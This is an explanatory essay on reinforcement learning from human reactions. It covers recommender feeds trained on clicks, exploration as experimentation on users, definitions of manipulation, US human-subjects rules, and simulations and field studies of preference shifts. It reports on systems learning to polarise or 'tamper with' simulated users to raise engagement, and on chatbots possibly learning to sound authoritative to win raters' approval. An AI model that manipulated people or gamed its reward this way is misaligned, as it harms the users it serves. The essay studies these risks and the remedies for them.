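# Should machines be rewarded for how people respond? Restrictions on reinforcement learning from human reactions, and the rules for experiments on people

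## What it means to reward a machine for how people respond

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains software by trial and error. The system tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned higher rewards. The reward can come from the result of a game, as in a chess program, or from people, as in some consumer products. A video app can count the seconds someone watches, a chatbot company can count presses of the thumbs-up button, and an exercise app can count the steps its user walks after a reminder. A human-response reward is one that engineers compute from what people do or say after the system has acted on them.

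Critics of this practice argue that such a system can get more reward by changing people than by serving them, for instance by making it harder for them to leave the screen. They also argue that trial and error on people is an experiment, and that nobody asked for their consent. Proposed responses range from banning this kind of training, to requiring consent and ethics review, to leaving it alone. Judging these proposals requires some knowledge of how the training works and of the rules that already govern research on people.

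### The loop and what it maximises

A feed is the stream of posts or videos that an app shows its user. At step $t$, the system receives a description of the situation, $s_t$, which includes what the user has opened lately, the time, and the available posts. It then picks an action, $a_t$, which is the next post to show. The user clicks or scrolls past, and the designers' formula turns that reaction into a reward, $r_t$, say 1 for a click and 0 for anything else. The next situation, $s_{t+1}$, differs from $s_t$ partly because of the post the user has just seen. The policy, $\pi$, is the rule that maps situations to actions.

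Learning means adjusting the policy in the light of the rewards. In the simplest version the system keeps a running estimate $Q$ of what each kind of post earns in each kind of situation, and after every showing it moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards what happened:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

With an estimate of 0.20 and $\alpha = 0.1$, a click raises the estimate to 0.28 and a scroll-past lowers it to 0.18. The policy mostly shows posts with high estimates, so posts that people click appear more often. Large products replace the table of estimates with a neural network, but the adjustment goes in the same direction.

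This version looks no further than the next click. The general objective of RL is the expected sum of all future rewards, with later ones discounted:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right],\qquad 0\le\gamma<1$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets the horizon, which is how far into the future training counts rewards. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, and engineers call the system myopic. A click ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of a click now at $\gamma = 0.9$, and about 0.90 at $\gamma = 0.99$. To train for a longer horizon, the update above replaces $r$ with $r$ plus $\gamma$ times the estimated worth of the situation that follows.

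The horizon can change what a system shows a user, even when the user, the posts and the reward formula stay the same. Suppose a feed can show her one of two things. An ordinary post has a 0.5 chance of a click and doesn't change her habits, so every later step also earns 0.5. The first episode of a long series has only a 0.3 chance of a click, but it changes her habits, and every later step earns 0.6. A myopic system, which counts only the immediate click, picks the ordinary post. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the ordinary post is worth $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5.0$ and the series $0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.6/(1-0.9) = 5.7$, so the system picks the series. It does so whenever $\gamma$ is above $2/3$.

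The sum doesn't show why her later clicks went up. The series may have taught her to enjoy astronomy, or it may have left her restless whenever she put the phone down, but the later steps earn 0.6 either way. When a system's own outputs change what a person wants or believes, the change is called a preference shift, and researchers have produced such shifts in simulated feeds. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that no recommender can addict anybody in a single step, but a capable one that optimises over many steps could do so gradually. They don't regard a short horizon as safe either, because clickbait and angry posts bring immediate reward. They note that platforms first became interested in long-horizon RL partly to get rid of clickbait.

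### Four arrangements that the debate runs together

People who argue about "training on users" may mean any of four arrangements, and the two complaints apply much more to some than to others.

In live learning, the system learns while people use the product. It shows a post, records the reaction and updates its policy, so the next user gets a slightly different one. The system tries things out on the same people who supply its reward, so both complaints apply in full.

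Engineers can instead train on a log of what an earlier policy showed people and how they reacted. Nobody sees anything new while the training runs, so the complaint about experiments is much weaker at that stage. The complaint about changing people still applies, because the reward is still a count of clicks. Engineers can learn from the log only the value of actions that the old policy sometimes took, and they have to correct for how rarely it took them. If the old policy showed a kind of post 1% of the time and the new one would show it 50% of the time, each logged showing counts fifty times. A useful log therefore usually includes some past experimentation. If a company deploys the new policy, logs the reactions and retrains every night, the process differs from live learning only by a day's delay.

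Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common final stage of chatbot training, normally takes its reward from paid raters rather than users. The raters compare pairs of answers, and a separate model learns to give each answer a score $R$ such that the predicted chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)})$; a one-point lead gives 73%. The company then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score higher. Raters know that they are judging outputs and are paid for it. People who use the chatbot later supply no reward. The chatbot still has an incentive to win the raters' approval by any available means. Carroll and colleagues mention the suggestion that chatbots sound authoritative even when wrong because the tone fools raters. If that is right, users are exposed to a habit the chatbot learned from raters. A company that replaces the raters' comparisons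 with its users' thumbs-up is learning from users, live or from a log, whatever it calls the method.

An A/B test needs no learning system. Staff write two versions of a page, software randomly assigns users to them, and after a week or so someone compares the figures and picks a version. This is an experiment on people, who usually don't know about it. Unlike in a learning system, their reactions don't automatically determine what the product does next, but that difference shrinks when a company runs hundreds of tests and keeps whatever raises viewing time. Carroll and colleagues argue that repeated retraining and tuning on short-term measures might push a recommender towards long-run manipulation even where nobody uses RL explicitly, because the company keeps the settings that make the most money.

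A law banning RL on users would therefore not cover the A/B test, and a law about experiments on users might well not cover training on old logs. Drafters have to decide which of the two complaints they want to address.

### Exploration as experimentation

A system that always took the action with the highest estimate would be stuck with its early mistakes. If the first few people shown a cookery video scroll past it, the system lowers its estimate for cookery videos and never shows one again. Designers therefore make the system explore, which means sometimes taking an action to learn its effect even when another has a higher estimate. The simplest method is to explore in a fixed share of decisions. If a system makes one decision for each of a million users and explores in 5% of them, 50,000 people get an action that it does not estimate to be best.

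A feed makes many decisions for each user, which quickly raises the number of users exposed to exploration. If a user sees twenty posts a day and each has a 5% chance of being exploratory, the chance of seeing at least one exploratory post is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. That is 640,000 of the million users every day. For nearly all of them, the consequence is a dull video. How much exploration matters depends on the actions the system can choose from, and it matters more when those are drug doses than when they are video thumbnails.

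In *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), Bird, Barocas and colleagues called this autonomous experimentation and argued that it deserved separate scrutiny. Computer scientists had run large experiments on users for years, they wrote, and the public had already argued about Facebook's. But few had noticed a new kind of system that runs the experiments itself, which companies were already trying out on a massive scale. They considered the ethical questions urgent because the technique was reaching infrastructure on which whole populations depend, such as transport and health care. Microsoft's page for a related research project, *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation*, says that even scientists had hardly discussed how such experiments are designed or how they affect individuals and communities.

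Bird and her co-authors also asked how far these systems resist some of the common mitigations. They might, because someone running an A/B test could describe both versions to participants beforehand, while the operator of an exploring system doesn't know which action it will try on whom, and could describe only the range of possible actions and the rule for choosing among them. An A/B test also ends, whereas exploration continues for as long as the product runs, since tastes and content keep changing. In their talk on the paper, Bird and colleagues measured the practice against three principles from research ethics, which they translated as protecting users' autonomy, minimising the risk to them, and spreading that risk fairly. Refined methods of exploration can make the risk less fairly spread. They focus on cases where the estimates are uncertain, which wastes fewer trials overall but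 can concentrate them on people the system has little data about, such as newcomers or speakers of small languages.

A company that changes its feed for everybody without testing also exposes people to something of unknown effect, but it exposes a million of them instead of 50,000 and learns less from it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks exploration is wrong in itself. However, it doesn't address consent, and it assumes that the reward is well chosen. If the reward is badly chosen, better exploration leads the system to harmful actions sooner.

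### When influence becomes manipulation

The complaint about exploration concerns procedure. The other complaint, about changing people, requires a way to distinguish manipulation from the ordinary influence of a book or teacher. Carroll and colleagues reviewed existing definitions of manipulation and found that they rely on four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Each is a plausible test, but each is difficult to apply to a machine.

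A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so would raise its reward in training. A causal influence diagram can show whether such an incentive exists. Its arrows connect the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world, and the reward. If a path runs from a decision through some fact to the reward, the system has an incentive to control that fact. In the diagram of a feed, one arrow runs from today's post to the user's state tomorrow, and another runs from that state to tomorrow's clicks. If training rewards tomorrow's clicks, the system has an incentive to control the user's state. Such diagrams are hard to draw because nobody can say with confidence where a person's beliefs end and her preferences begin, or whether the system's internal workings divide the world in any such way. A system can also learn manipulation from its training data without being rewarded for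 it, as when a language model learns to imitate manipulative text. And a system that has an incentive to influence people may not do so, because it may have too little data or capacity.

Even so, incentive looks like the most usable of the four for a regulator, because much of it lies in the reward formula and the horizon, which engineers write down. Carroll and colleagues expect a significant share of learned manipulation to come from training incentives, and they describe ways to change them. Designers can remove the actions that influence people, penalise influence in the reward, or train the system on a deliberately false model in which its outputs have no effect on some part of the user's state.

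Intent would distinguish a system that manipulates reliably from one that does so by accident. The paper counts a system as having intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour affects an objective, a definition that makes no claim about machine minds. Hal Ashton, one of the co-authors, had earlier proposed conditions modelled on criminal law: the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause that result, and benefits from it. Foresight is the hard condition to check, because many RL systems hold no explicit prediction of consequences that an inspector could read, and whatever they have learned about people is spread through the network's parameters. An inspector could instead test the system from the outside, by changing how its actions affect the world and seeing whether its policy adapts to keep its influence. This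 is a sensible test, but it needs access that companies seldom give to outsiders.

Dropping intent from the definition also has a drawback. An exploring system may once, at random, take an action that is covert, harmful and rewarded. Without an intent requirement, this counts as manipulation even though the system has no tendency to do it again. Carroll and his co-authors find such a definition somewhat too loose, but a regulator concerned mainly with the person affected might accept it.

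Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It separates manipulation from persuasion, where the person knows about the influence and accepts it, and from coercion, where she knows about it and does not accept it. The paper finds no general rule for what a person must be unaware of for influence to count as covert. A user may know that software ranks her feed but not what reward it trains on, or she may understand the reward but not know that she has been singled out for a trial. Interviews are a poor way to measure awareness, because people who are asked about a particular influence tend to agree that they felt it. Designers who do not understand the strategy a network has learned cannot disclose it accurately.

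Identifying harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and people change anyway. If the baseline is the person as she was at the start, every effect counts as damage, including what she learned from the news. If the baseline is her life without the recommender, someone has to decide whether that means a random feed, a chronological feed, a competitor's product, or no app at all. Her politics might have become more extreme without the recommender, and it is far from obvious that a system should preserve that shift. Some authors avoid the question by treating all intentional influence as manipulative, but that would include a tutoring program that learns which order of exercises best teaches mathematics, even though its purpose is to influence the pupil. Carroll and colleagues recommend precaution, including easier audits, without waiting for a definition that everybody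 accepts.

### The rules for research on people

Research ethics, by contrast, focuses mostly on what happens before the experiment, and much less on whether an influence turned out to be manipulative. Its founding document in the United States is the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979 after the exposure of the Tuskegee study. In that study, government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated. The report is based on three principles. Respect for persons requires that people decide for themselves whether to take part. Beneficence requires that researchers keep the risks low and in proportion to the benefits. Justice requires that researchers choose fairly who bears the risks. Bird and her co-authors applied these principles to users of software.

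The Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects, gives the principles legal form. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and fifteen other departments and agencies issued the current version in January 2017, and most of its requirements became compulsory in January 2019. It was still in force on 9 July 2026, according to eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, part of the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, a newsletter article openly hostile to the administration, reports that HHS has given notice of a forthcoming revision. The notice does not itself change the rule, but the revision would reportedly redefine undue influence, among other things.

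What the rule covers depends on two definitions in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). Research is a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator obtains and uses information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator obtains or uses. Intervention includes manipulating a person's environment for research purposes. A live trial on a feed would count as an intervention if its purpose was research, and the users would be human subjects even if their names were removed. Training on an old log with all identifiers removed would probably involve no human subjects.

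Where the rule applies, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve the study before it starts, unless the study is exempt. The board has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no tie to the institution, and members may not vote on projects in which they have a conflicting interest. Researchers must also obtain informed consent. They must explain the study's purpose, expected duration, procedures, foreseeable risks and possible benefits in language participants understand, and tell participants that they may refuse or leave without penalty.

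The board can waive consent if it finds and documents five things:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations.
- The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
- If they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do the work without it in that form.
- The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
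- Whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive further information afterwards.

A modest test of a feed's layout could plausibly meet all five conditions. So even a company that fully complied with the Common Rule might run some experiments without asking for users' consent. Its main gain would be an outside judgement on which experiments could skip that step.

The rules also exempt benign behavioural interventions. These must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a lasting adverse effect, and the investigator must have no reason to expect that people will find them offensive or embarrassing. The examples in HHS's text are playing an online game, solving puzzles under various noise conditions, and dividing a small sum of cash with somebody else. Advisers to HHS (2017) took "brief" to apply only to the intervention, so data collection may last longer.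 Only adults qualify, and they must agree beforehand to both the intervention and the data collection. The information must also be anonymous, or harmless to the subject if disclosed, or have passed a limited review by a board. If the researchers deceive people about the purpose, the exemption covers only those who agreed in advance to be misled. A feed that trains on its users for years would be hard to fit under this exemption, because it isn't brief and, unless one reads the terms of service very broadly, nobody has agreed to the intervention.

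The rule doesn't cover most product testing. It applies to research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, if that agency has adopted the rule for that purpose. A company that tests its own product on its own users with its own money usually meets none of these conditions, however risky the test. A firm that wants to know which version keeps its customers watching can also claim that its test isn't research under the rule's definition, because it is meant to inform a business decision and not to contribute to general knowledge. Funding usually matters more than this definition, though. The same experiment can need a board's approval when a university team runs it on a federal grant, but not when a platform runs it on a hundred times as many people. States can add their own protections under the rule.

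If the Common Rule were simply extended to companies, parts of it would fit learning systems poorly. Researchers must get the board's approval before they change an approved study, except to remove an immediate hazard, but a learning system constantly changes what it does to people. A board would have to approve the algorithm, the list of permitted actions and the reward in advance, and accept that it cannot know which action any given person will receive. Under the rule, boards should also disregard the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A board that followed this instruction would weigh the risk to the 50,000 people in the exploration group but might never consider what the finished policy does to everyone else, which would leave much of the complaint about changing people outside its remit.

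### Where a restriction can take hold

Legislators and researchers have proposed several kinds of restriction. A ban on the training method would forbid companies to use people's reactions as a reward, regardless of what the system learned from them. Consent and review requirements would allow the training and the experiments if users agreed beforehand and a board approved. A ban on manipulative effects would allow the method but penalise the outcome, so its scope would depend on how the law defines intent, covertness and harm. Limits on engagement as a goal would restrict the reward formula. A company could still train on human responses, but not to increase the time people spend or to make use habitual.

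## News and video feeds trained on clicks and viewing time

The best-known argument against rewarding machines for how people respond is about feeds. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, made it to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). He said that recommender systems, the software that picks posts and videos, appear to get clicks by gradually changing people's behaviour rather than by finding content that suits them. It is easy to show on paper that changing people's behaviour could increase clicks, but much harder to find out whether this happens on real platforms.

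### The argument about predictable users

Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. Engineers reward the system for clicks or for time spent on the platform.
2. What the system shows someone today affects what she will click on later.
3. Some people's clicks are easier to predict than others'.
4. A system that counts later clicks therefore earns more if it makes her more predictable.
5. People with extreme views and tastes are more predictable, so users drift towards the extremes.

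Russell presents the last step as common sense. He adds that the algorithms are neutral, so nobody at the company has to favour any political side.

A feed can get more clicks from a user with predictable tastes because it can choose which items to show her. Suppose one user clicks on half the political items and half the football items she sees, while another clicks on 80% of the political items and 10% of the football items. The second user would click less often on an even mix of the two, but a feed that knows her taste can show her only politics and get 0.8 clicks per item instead of 0.5. Predictability alone isn't enough, since a person who never clicks on anything is also perfectly predictable. A strong interest in model railways would work just as well if there were enough videos about them, so the claim that extreme political views are especially profitable needs separate evidence.

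An invented example shows how long such a change takes to pay off. Ordinary items earn 0.5 clicks each. Extreme items earn 0.3 each for the first five steps, while the user doesn't much like them, and 0.8 each from then on, once she has changed. After eight steps the ordinary items have earned 4.0 clicks and the extreme ones 3.9. After nine steps the totals are 4.5 and 4.7, so changing the user pays from the ninth step on. With a discount factor of $\gamma$ and a user who stays indefinitely, the extreme items win when

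$$0.3\,(1-\gamma^5)+0.8\,\gamma^5>0.5,\quad\text{that is,}\quad \gamma^5>0.4,$$

which requires a discount factor above about 0.83. A myopic system compares 0.3 with 0.5 and never starts. If the change took twenty steps instead of five, the threshold would rise to about 0.955.

The example assumes that the change always works. If people are hard to change, as a sceptic may argue, the incentive is much weaker but doesn't disappear. Suppose the five extreme items change only one user in ten, and the system goes back to ordinary items with the other nine. The attempt still loses one click per user, but the average gain afterwards is 0.03 clicks per step instead of 0.3. The system then comes out ahead only from the 39th step, and $\gamma$ has to exceed about 0.97 for the attempt to be worthwhile. A heavy user may scroll past 39 items in one sitting. Even if the feed gains far more by matching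 items to the tastes people already have, noise alone wouldn't hide a gap of 0.03 from a large platform, since a few thousand independent observations on each side are enough to detect it. It is harder for the system to connect a click today with an item it showed weeks ago.

### Simulated users

Researchers first tested the argument on simulated users. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) named the suspected behaviour "user tampering". A system exploits user tampering if its policy sometimes makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make, with the same training, in a world where recommendations did not affect people's preferences.

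In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender shows a user thirty political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The simulation represents the user as three probabilities, one for clicking on an article from each source. A "strong left" user starts at 0.4 for the left-wing source and 0.1 for each of the others. Seeing an article from the opposing side raises a partisan user's probability of clicking on later articles from her own side, up to 0.75. The researchers based this rule on field research in which exposure to opposing views strengthened the views people already held. The recommender has no access to the probabilities and records only how many articles it has shown from each source and how many the user clicked on.

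They trained it with Q-learning, a standard RL method, on five kinds of user, then ran the policy 10,000 times on each. With left-wing users, the policy mostly showed centrist and left-wing articles in the first quarter of the episode, and the clicks revealed which kind of user it had. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on. For the rest of the episode it showed left-wing articles, which the users were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use this approach with centrists, because in their case there was nothing to exploit. The policy behaved the same way with users who had not been part of the training.

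Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained policy with a crude rule that picks sources at random for ten articles and then sticks with the most-clicked one. The rule collected similar rewards, so tampering with users had gained the policy surprisingly little. They find this worrying, because training kept settling on tampering although a fairly harmless policy would have done about as well. But the crude rule also polarises users a little, because it shows them some opposing articles by chance. A cleaner comparison would retrain the recommender with the polarising effect switched off, as their own definition suggests.

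Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) tested the step about predictability more directly in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. In their model, each user's taste is a point on a circle, and all users start near the same point. At each step a user chooses from a short list, usually picking an item close to her taste, and then her taste moves a little towards what she expects the feed to keep offering. That last rule comes from an economic theory in which people choose convenient preferences. The researchers also made users choose less randomly in certain regions of the circle, so that a feed could earn more reward from anyone it moved there.

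The RL system drove users far from their original tastes and gathered them in one region. A myopic system trained in the same setting produced the same kind of shift, but a much smaller one. Over an episode, the RL system scored 7.49 for engagement and the myopic system 5.71. Carroll and colleagues then scored the same choices by the users' original tastes, and the RL system got −0.08 and the myopic system 1.99. Judged by those tastes, the feed that engaged users most gave them nothing of value.

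In both simulations, the programmers gave the simulated users the weakness that the system later exploited. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which RL would act on its incentive, and that they cannot guarantee the same results with real people. Neither study can show whether people can be polarised in the way the code assumes, or by how much. The simulations do establish that ordinary training will find such a weakness if it exists. The recommender learned to polarise users from clicks alone, without being instructed to.

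How much the assumed user matters becomes clear when researchers change her. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), for instance, puts opinions on a scale from −1 (against some policy) to +1 (in favour). A user who starts at $x_0$ and always clicks on what a platform with position $u_0$ shows her ends up at

$$\eta x_0+(1-\eta)u_0,$$

where $\eta$ measures how firmly she holds on to her first opinion. With $\eta=0.6$, an opponent at −1 whose feed is all at +1 ends at −0.2. But a user who clicks less and less often returns to her starting point, and one who stops clicking when she notices a certain amount of drift never moves further than that. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the model to users whose friends influence them too, and again those who sometimes ignore recommendations can limit the drift. *The Feedback Loop Between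 Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) points out that earlier work had assumed users who always click. Real users are somewhere in between, and they can only resist a drift they notice.

A platform can also lose users by pushing them towards extreme views. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) deliberately rewarded an agent for polarising simulated users. The agent learned to build up a user's engagement before introducing extreme content, and it moved beliefs towards both ends of the scale. But nearly half of the users who began in the centre quit. Each departure would reduce the reward of a system trained only on viewing time, so that system would learn to be more careful with these users. The experiment is better evidence of what a propagandist could do with a feed than of what a feed does by accident.

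### What the platforms have disclosed

Russell's mechanism requires a system that counts later rewards, and some platforms have published descriptions of such systems. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes one that Google built into YouTube. It picks candidates from millions of videos and is trained to maximise the discounted sum of rewards over a user's whole sequence of visits, with clicks and watch time as the signs of satisfaction. The engineers tested it in live experiments on YouTube.

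YouTube collects the data every few hours rather than updating the system after each click. Much of the data comes from other recommenders that follow quite different policies, so the engineers correct for how often those policies showed each video. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts a small simulation in which a learner with this correction found the best item, while one without it settled on middling items.

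The correction at YouTube has a limit that bears on the argument about changing people. To estimate exactly what a new policy $\pi$ would earn from the log of an old policy $\beta$, engineers have to multiply the ratios

$$\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

for the current step and all later steps, and also adjust for how often each policy leads users into each situation. The product swings so wildly that the estimate becomes useless, so Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current step. In effect, the system learns how much people watched after a certain video when the old policies chose what came next. That is enough to discover a single video that keeps people watching for longer. It is a poor way to discover a campaign like the one in the invented example, which pays only if five extreme items follow one another. If an old policy showed such items 1% of the time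 and independently, five in a row would turn up once in ten billion sequences. Real feeds do serve similar items in runs, so the true figure would be higher.

This obstacle is getting smaller. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a system that also learns only from recorded sessions but multiplies the ratios over several steps. Such a system is more likely to estimate the value of a whole sequence correctly, but its estimates are noisier. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of five actions, a single logged session counts 32 times.

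Facebook's disclosed system comes closer to live learning, though it decided whether to send notifications and didn't rank the feed. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018) reported in *Horizon* that the company had previously used supervised learning, training a model on past examples to predict whether someone would click on a notification or interact meaningfully because of it. That approach missed effects that appeared long after the decision to send. The RL system estimated the long-term value $Q$ of sending a notification and of dropping it, and sent it if the value of sending was sufficiently higher. The reward counted interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent. Facebook retrained the system every day on data from the people exposed to it, and the system sometimes chose actions to explore their effects.

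In a test, the RL system at first performed about as well as the old system, then did better as it learned from its own choices. Gauci and colleagues reported a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions, and Facebook replaced the old system for certain types of notification. As in the earlier example of the astronomy series, higher activity doesn't show whether the notifications served people better.

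Both papers are eight years old, so they don't show what YouTube or Facebook runs now. More recent papers show that long-term goals are spreading faster than full RL. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports that companies in the industry still commonly predict the chance of a brief engagement and show whatever scores highest. It also describes how Spotify simplified a general RL model into a formula that combines a short-term prediction with a forecast of the listening habit a recommendation might create. Pinterest engineers added rewards for deeper sessions and for interests outside a user's established ones. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that this method increased engagement and retention in live tests and that Pinterest uses it in several parts of its product. Netflix weights its training examples by estimates of long-term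 satisfaction, which *GenRec* (2026) describes as easier to deploy and maintain than full RL.

Some platforms do use full reinforcement learning. *xMTF* (2025) describes an RL system that combines predictions of likes, follows, comments and viewing into one score for ranking videos. When a user leaves a session, her data goes straight into training, and the updated model then ranks videos for others. The engineers compared the system with its predecessor over seven days, mainly by daily watch time, which they treat as a sign of overall satisfaction.

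### Experiments on real feeds

Russell told the senators that large experiments to test his hypothesis were impossible because social media companies kept their systems secret and wouldn't cooperate with researchers in good faith. Two days after the hearing, academics who had worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, published the first results of experiments from the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months. Their samples were 23,391 consenting users on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their polarisation, political knowledge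 and other main attitudes did not change significantly.

*Like-minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. The cut had no measurable effect on eight attitudes specified in advance, including ideological extremity and dislike of the other party.

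This counts against a strong form of Russell's claim, in which ranking keeps people extreme from week to week. It counts less against the idea that ranking changes people slowly. The participants had used ranked feeds for years, and three months may be too short to undo any effect. Their friends also kept their usual feeds and went on posting as before. And the surveys measured political attitudes, but the argument concerns anything that makes a person's clicks predictable, most of which has nothing to do with politics.

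*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), by Milli, Carroll and colleagues, audited Twitter's engagement ranking. It compared the posts the ranking chose for 806 users in early 2023 with those they would have seen in chronological order, and had the users rate both sets. Of the political posts the ranking chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users said the ranked political posts made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer them to the chronological ones. So the ranking matched what people clicked on better than what they said they wanted. The audit could not show whether users' views were any different a month later.

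Two experiments on X (formerly Twitter) did find changes in attitudes. For *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds without the company's cooperation. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 volunteers saw either more or fewer posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. Their feelings towards the other party moved by about two points on a 100-point scale, colder with more of these posts and warmer with fewer. The study shows that a feed's order can shift feelings within days, but not that X's own system had learned to shift them, since the researchers chose the direction.

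*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's ranking on nearly 5,000 active American users for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on some questions. They became about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasised. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect. The researchers' explanation is that the ranked feed led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was off. That would also help explain why the Meta experiments, which only took the ranking away, found so little. Neither switch had a significant effect on party identification or on dislike of the other party, so the pattern looks more like a shift towards conservative positions than the general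 drift to the extremes that Russell expected.

Lasting changes in clicks are even harder to interpret than survey answers, because the software learns as well as the person. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports on a temporary campaign that promoted one category of content in a feed. If the recommender's estimate of a user's interest in the category had been too low, her responses during the campaign corrected it, and the feed went on showing her more of that content afterwards. On this explanation, the lasting effect comes from the corrected estimate, but someone who saw only her clicks might conclude that the campaign had changed her tastes.

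The objection that there is little evidence of changed preferences is therefore largely right. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. Since then, the experiments on X have shown that the order of a feed can slightly change some attitudes. But none of these field experiments compared a long-horizon RL system with a myopic one or tested whether a system had learned to make its users more predictable. The companies could run that comparison, since they already test different rankings on their users. They would have to survey users about their tastes and opinions for months and publish the results.

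### Ordinary ranking, short horizons and penalties

Another objection is that feeds do change people, but RL is not to blame. At the time of the audit, Twitter's ranking system used supervised learning to predict likes, replies and other responses, then added the predictions up with fixed weights. It did not optimize over a long horizon, but it still selected angrier posts. The myopic system in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues also shifted its users' tastes. A law that applied only to RL would have covered neither system.

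The training method still matters despite this objection. A myopic system is trained only to get the next click, so it changes people only as a by-product. When changing them would make the next click less likely, as in the invented example, this training discourages it. Long-horizon training can reward the same change if it leads to enough later clicks. Both simulations and the arithmetic show this difference. The size of the extra effect on real people is unknown, and it might be small compared with the effect of choosing clicks as the reward.

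The simplest technical remedy is to keep the horizon short. This removes the incentive to change users for later gain, but it also loses some benefits of long horizons. *RecoMind* (2025) describes greedy one-step recommenders as prone to repetitive and narrow content because they disregard everything after the next click. A limit on the horizon is also easy to evade without RL. Engineers can add to each item's immediate score a forecast of how much it will help retain the user, as the systems at Netflix and Pinterest do in different ways. In the invented example, a bonus of 0.25 would lift the extreme item's score from 0.3 to 0.55, above the ordinary item's 0.5, so a ranker that looks only one step ahead would choose it. An inspector would find a discount factor of zero even though the reward now included the long-term goal.

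A different remedy would reward the system for the engagement that a fixed model of the user predicts, rather than for how she actually reacts, so the system would gain nothing by changing her. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this more promising than other fixes borrowed from research on RL systems that tamper with their own reward. Most of those fixes require that the system's observations reveal nothing about the user's hidden preferences, and a recommender that met this requirement couldn't learn what anyone likes. But the fixed model can become outdated. If a user develops an interest in politics by herself, a system using last year's model of her would keep treating her as if she had none. To update the model safely, engineers would have to distinguish such natural changes from those the feed caused. Kasirzadeh and Evans instead suggest using RL to serve the interests of content creators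 or society and a separate system without RL to represent the user, though they haven't built this.

Carroll and colleagues keep the long horizon and penalise the shift. Let $\hat r(u)$ be the value of the chosen item to someone with tastes $u$. Their system maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r(u_t)+\nu_1\,\hat r(u_0)+\nu_2\,\hat r(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\right],$$

where $u_t$ stands for the user's current tastes, $u_0$ for her tastes at the start, and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ for the tastes she would have developed with a random feed. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ determine how much the two comparisons count, and in the experiments all three terms counted equally. An item earns full reward only if it would also have suited the person she was, or would have become without the recommender's choices.

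In the simulation, the penalty raised the RL system's score, measured by users' original tastes, from −0.08 to 6.21. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this slightly lower, but it is a loss of almost 30%. Few companies would accept such a loss voluntarily, and a competitor without the penalty would keep the higher engagement.

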